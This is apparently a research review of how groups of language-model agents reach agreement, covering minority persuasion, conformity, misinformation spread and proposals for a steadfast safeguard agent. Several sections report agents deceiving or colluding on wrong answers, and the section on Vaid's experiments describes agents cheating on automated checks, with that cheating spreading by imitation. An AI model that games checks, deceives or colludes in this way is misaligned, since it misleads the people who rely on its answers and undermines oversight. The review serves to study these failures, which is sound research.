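Mansuri and colleagues studied whether a correct minority of agents can persuade a wrong majority. In their main task, five agents compared two job candidates, and the better candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An informed agent also had private notes with four findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counted five for the stronger and four for the weaker and chose correctly. Each of the other agents had private notes with two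 findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counted three for the stronger and four for the weaker and chose wrongly.

Zero to three of the five agents were informed. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one of its private findings. The researchers ran 120 of these tasks with nine models.

They also built a mathematical model of the discussion that uses their rates *c* and *a*. The rate *c* is how often agents that privately disagree with the majority state its answer anyway, and *a* is how often those agents then change their private answers too. A third rate, γ, measures net correction, which is the rate at which agents that see dissent switch from wrong to right minus the rate at which they switch from right to wrong.

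Suppose almost every agent is wrong, so that each correct agent faces a wrong majority. In each round, the correct minority loses a fraction *ca* of its members, who state the majority's answer and come to hold it. The remaining 1 − *c* state their own answer, and the reconsideration this causes adds a fraction (1 − *c*)γ. The minority's size is therefore multiplied each round by:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

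The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which happens when:

c < γ / (γ + a)

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a correct minority spreads if its members give way in public less than about 55% of the time, and disappears if they give way more often.

Any advantage a correct minority has in this model comes from γ. The researchers assume that an agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.8, a correct dissenter persuades four agents for every one persuaded by an equally visible wrong dissenter. If *r* is 0.5, both persuade equally many, and γ is zero. If *r* is below 0.5, γ is negative, and speaking up helps a wrong minority grow.

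The results mostly matched the model's predictions. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less the group gained from discussion, both on the hiring task and on two of three other problem sets. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, while instructions to value cohesion increased it. In a further test with four AI models, replacing every public answer with the majority's removed nearly all the gain. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed.

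This shows that groups lose something when dissenters keep quiet, but it doesn't show that the other agents checked the dissenters' claims. When the researchers shuffled the dissent in saved transcripts, in most settings agents did not reconsider in proportion to the dissent they saw. Mansuri and colleagues therefore treat γ as a description of how answers changed, not as the effect of dissent. Groups that began with a wrong majority also recovered more often than the model predicted, and these recoveries happened when agents shared private findings. An agent that adds a newly shared finding to its count is checking the claim in a simple sense, but it would do the same if the finding came from a majority or from an agent that gave in the next round.

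The models that reason before answering also did not show the wider thinking Nemeth described. They tended to share findings that supported their own choice and hold back those that pointed to the right one. Models that could run with or without reasoning gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off.

### True and false claims compared

Huang and colleagues' planted agents were always wrong, so their success can't show whether correct ones would have done better. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which one or more of three debating agents received correct or misleading information. On one set of questions, correctly informing one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from informing all three, while misinforming one produced only 25% to 28% of the damage from misinforming all three. The gap was smaller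 on a second set.

This is the best evidence that agents accept a minority more readily when it is right. But the percentages are shares of different totals: the gain in accuracy from informing all three agents, and the loss from misinforming all three. If the full gain were 20 points and the full loss 40, a lone informed agent would add about 10 to 16 points and a lone misinformed agent would remove 10 to 11, so the two could be almost equally influential. Correct information may also spread more easily because it agrees with what the model learned in training.

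The same study found that false claims spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. Discussion was better than a majority vote only when most of the agents were misinformed. When only one agent was misinformed, the others outvoted it in a vote, but it could persuade them in a debate. Discussion therefore gives a minority a chance to persuade the majority, whether the minority is right or wrong. Correct agents don't always use that chance, and those in Huang and colleagues' discussions often failed to reject the false answer openly.

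*MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, reports a more reassuring result. Even when three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer. The difference may arise because MADBench's agents proposed an answer before the debate, while Huang and colleagues' agents gave their first answer in a separate call. Ni found that a small model gave in far less often when it could see its previous answer.

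Agents can also change their answers when a source offers nothing to check. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made estimates for an audit and then received a challenge. An audit partner's unsupported challenge changed some estimates in all twelve settings tested, and a peer's did so in eleven. Yet several of the stronger models never lowered their estimate when the company's chief financial officer pressed them towards management's figure. The agents seem to have considered whether the challenger had a stake in the result, which is sensible but is a judgment about the source rather than the claim.

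Agents cannot check some claims because only one of them has seen the evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, a deceptive agent raised the share of votes for the false account by 44 percentage points. It also made groups less likely to reach consensus, so a minority that is wrong can disrupt a group without converting the majority.

### How minority views disappear

A correct minority can help a group only while it lasts. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory holds that people who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their side look smaller and discourages others from supporting it. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) looked for a similar pattern by varying whether agents saw earlier responses and whether they had an assigned persona. When agents had both, majority opinions became dominant. Agents that saw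 only earlier responses stayed close to what they had read, while the opinions of agents with only personas remained varied and showed no common trend. The study measured how opinions became concentrated, not whether they were correct, so it can't show whether a minority lasts longer when it is right.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares groups of agents with human groups on the Wason task, which has a correct answer. People see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number. Shao replayed 100 human discussions, giving each agent the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in ordinary chat mode or with reasoning.

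In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Only 0.2% of the agents never posted a message, compared with about 20% of the people across all 100 groups, so minority answers disappeared because agents changed them rather than because they stayed silent.

Shao also hid each agent's messages from the others, so each agent solved the problem again alone. The table shows how often all the agents in a group finished with the same answer.

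| Mode | Other agents' messages | All correct | All giving the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

Discussion doubled the chat agents' agreement on the right answer, but it raised their agreement on a wrong answer almost sevenfold. Agreement on a wrong answer should not have grown so much faster if the agents had mainly been checking one another's claims. The reasoning agents usually found the right answer without reading anyone's messages, so persuasion by a minority doesn't explain their success.

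Their success also depended on the familiar form of the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not separately track the groups in which a minority began with the right answer, which would show more directly whether correct minorities survive better than wrong ones.

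### The size and setting of a minority

Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues (2026), in *How does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?*, examined how the effect of misleading agents depends on group size. According to *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026), they found that the misleading agents' share of the group, rather than their number, predicts how often others defect. If so, a lone dissenter should lose influence as the group grows, because it makes up 20% of a group of five but only 5% of a group of twenty.

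Other results fit this less well. Huang and colleagues' single planted agent did about as well in a group of ten as with one partner, although its share fell from a half to a tenth. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, agents read arguments from two opponents for every ally. Several models moved further when the numbers rose from two opponents and one ally to six and three. This is only weak evidence that number matters separately from share, because the opponents' share of the group, counting the agent as its own ally, also rose from 50% to 60%.

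The same study found that the size of a meeting affects minorities. It placed the same agents in meetings of different sizes, with each pair meeting the same number of times in every arrangement. Larger meetings moved opinions further towards the initial majority in all six of the small models in the main experiment, by 1.72 percentage points on average. This effect is small, but the study measured only one step of influence, and the effect might accumulate over a longer discussion.

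### A steadfast agent as a safeguard

These results bear on a practical proposal to give a group one agent that will never abandon the group's original aims. Such an agent could keep an objection visible when others would withhold it. This could be valuable because forcing agents to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion in Mansuri and colleagues' experiment.

But steadfastness would help a harmful agent in the same way. Nothing in these studies suggests that a group would reliably side with the better of two equally persistent agents with opposite aims. According to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems found that making groups more suspicious suppressed correct dissent, while openness left them easier to manipulate.

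A safeguard based on evidence is more promising than one based on persistence. The steadfast agent could point to a rule or test result that the others can inspect, and each agent could record its own answer before reading anyone else's. Using a different model for some of the agents may also help. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), when the three models came from different developers, discussion worked better than combining their separate answers. An agent with the authority to stop an action would not need to persuade anyone, although the group would then depend on that agent's judgment.

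Research on cheating is more relevant to protecting a group's aims. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In one, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, without the teammate having to argue or persist. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents were also given a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

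Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that warnings from rule-following agents limited the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. This supports including an agent that follows the rules and objects when others break them, but the warnings may have worked by reminding the others of an instruction they already had. The result doesn't show that an agent could defend an aim the others had stopped accepting.

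Experiments on factual questions can't settle what would happen in disputes about values. Mansuri and colleagues need an answer key to calculate γ, and there is no answer key for whether fairness matters more than efficiency. Agents also can't check such a claim against an object, though they can still examine the reasons for it and its consequences.

Agents may behave differently on moral questions, the few available results suggest. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), an agent discussed moral questions in a group of four with varying numbers of supporters and opponents. Less capable models lost roughly the same amount of confidence with each added opponent. More capable models were most confident when they faced partial opposition, so a few dissenters may have made them firmer. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents held their assigned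 opinions more firmly than the students had. That comparison covered only five groups and 20 students, but its result was the opposite of the one on the card task. A steadfast agent that can correct a group's factual mistakes might therefore have little effect on the group's values, or might even strengthen the views it opposes.
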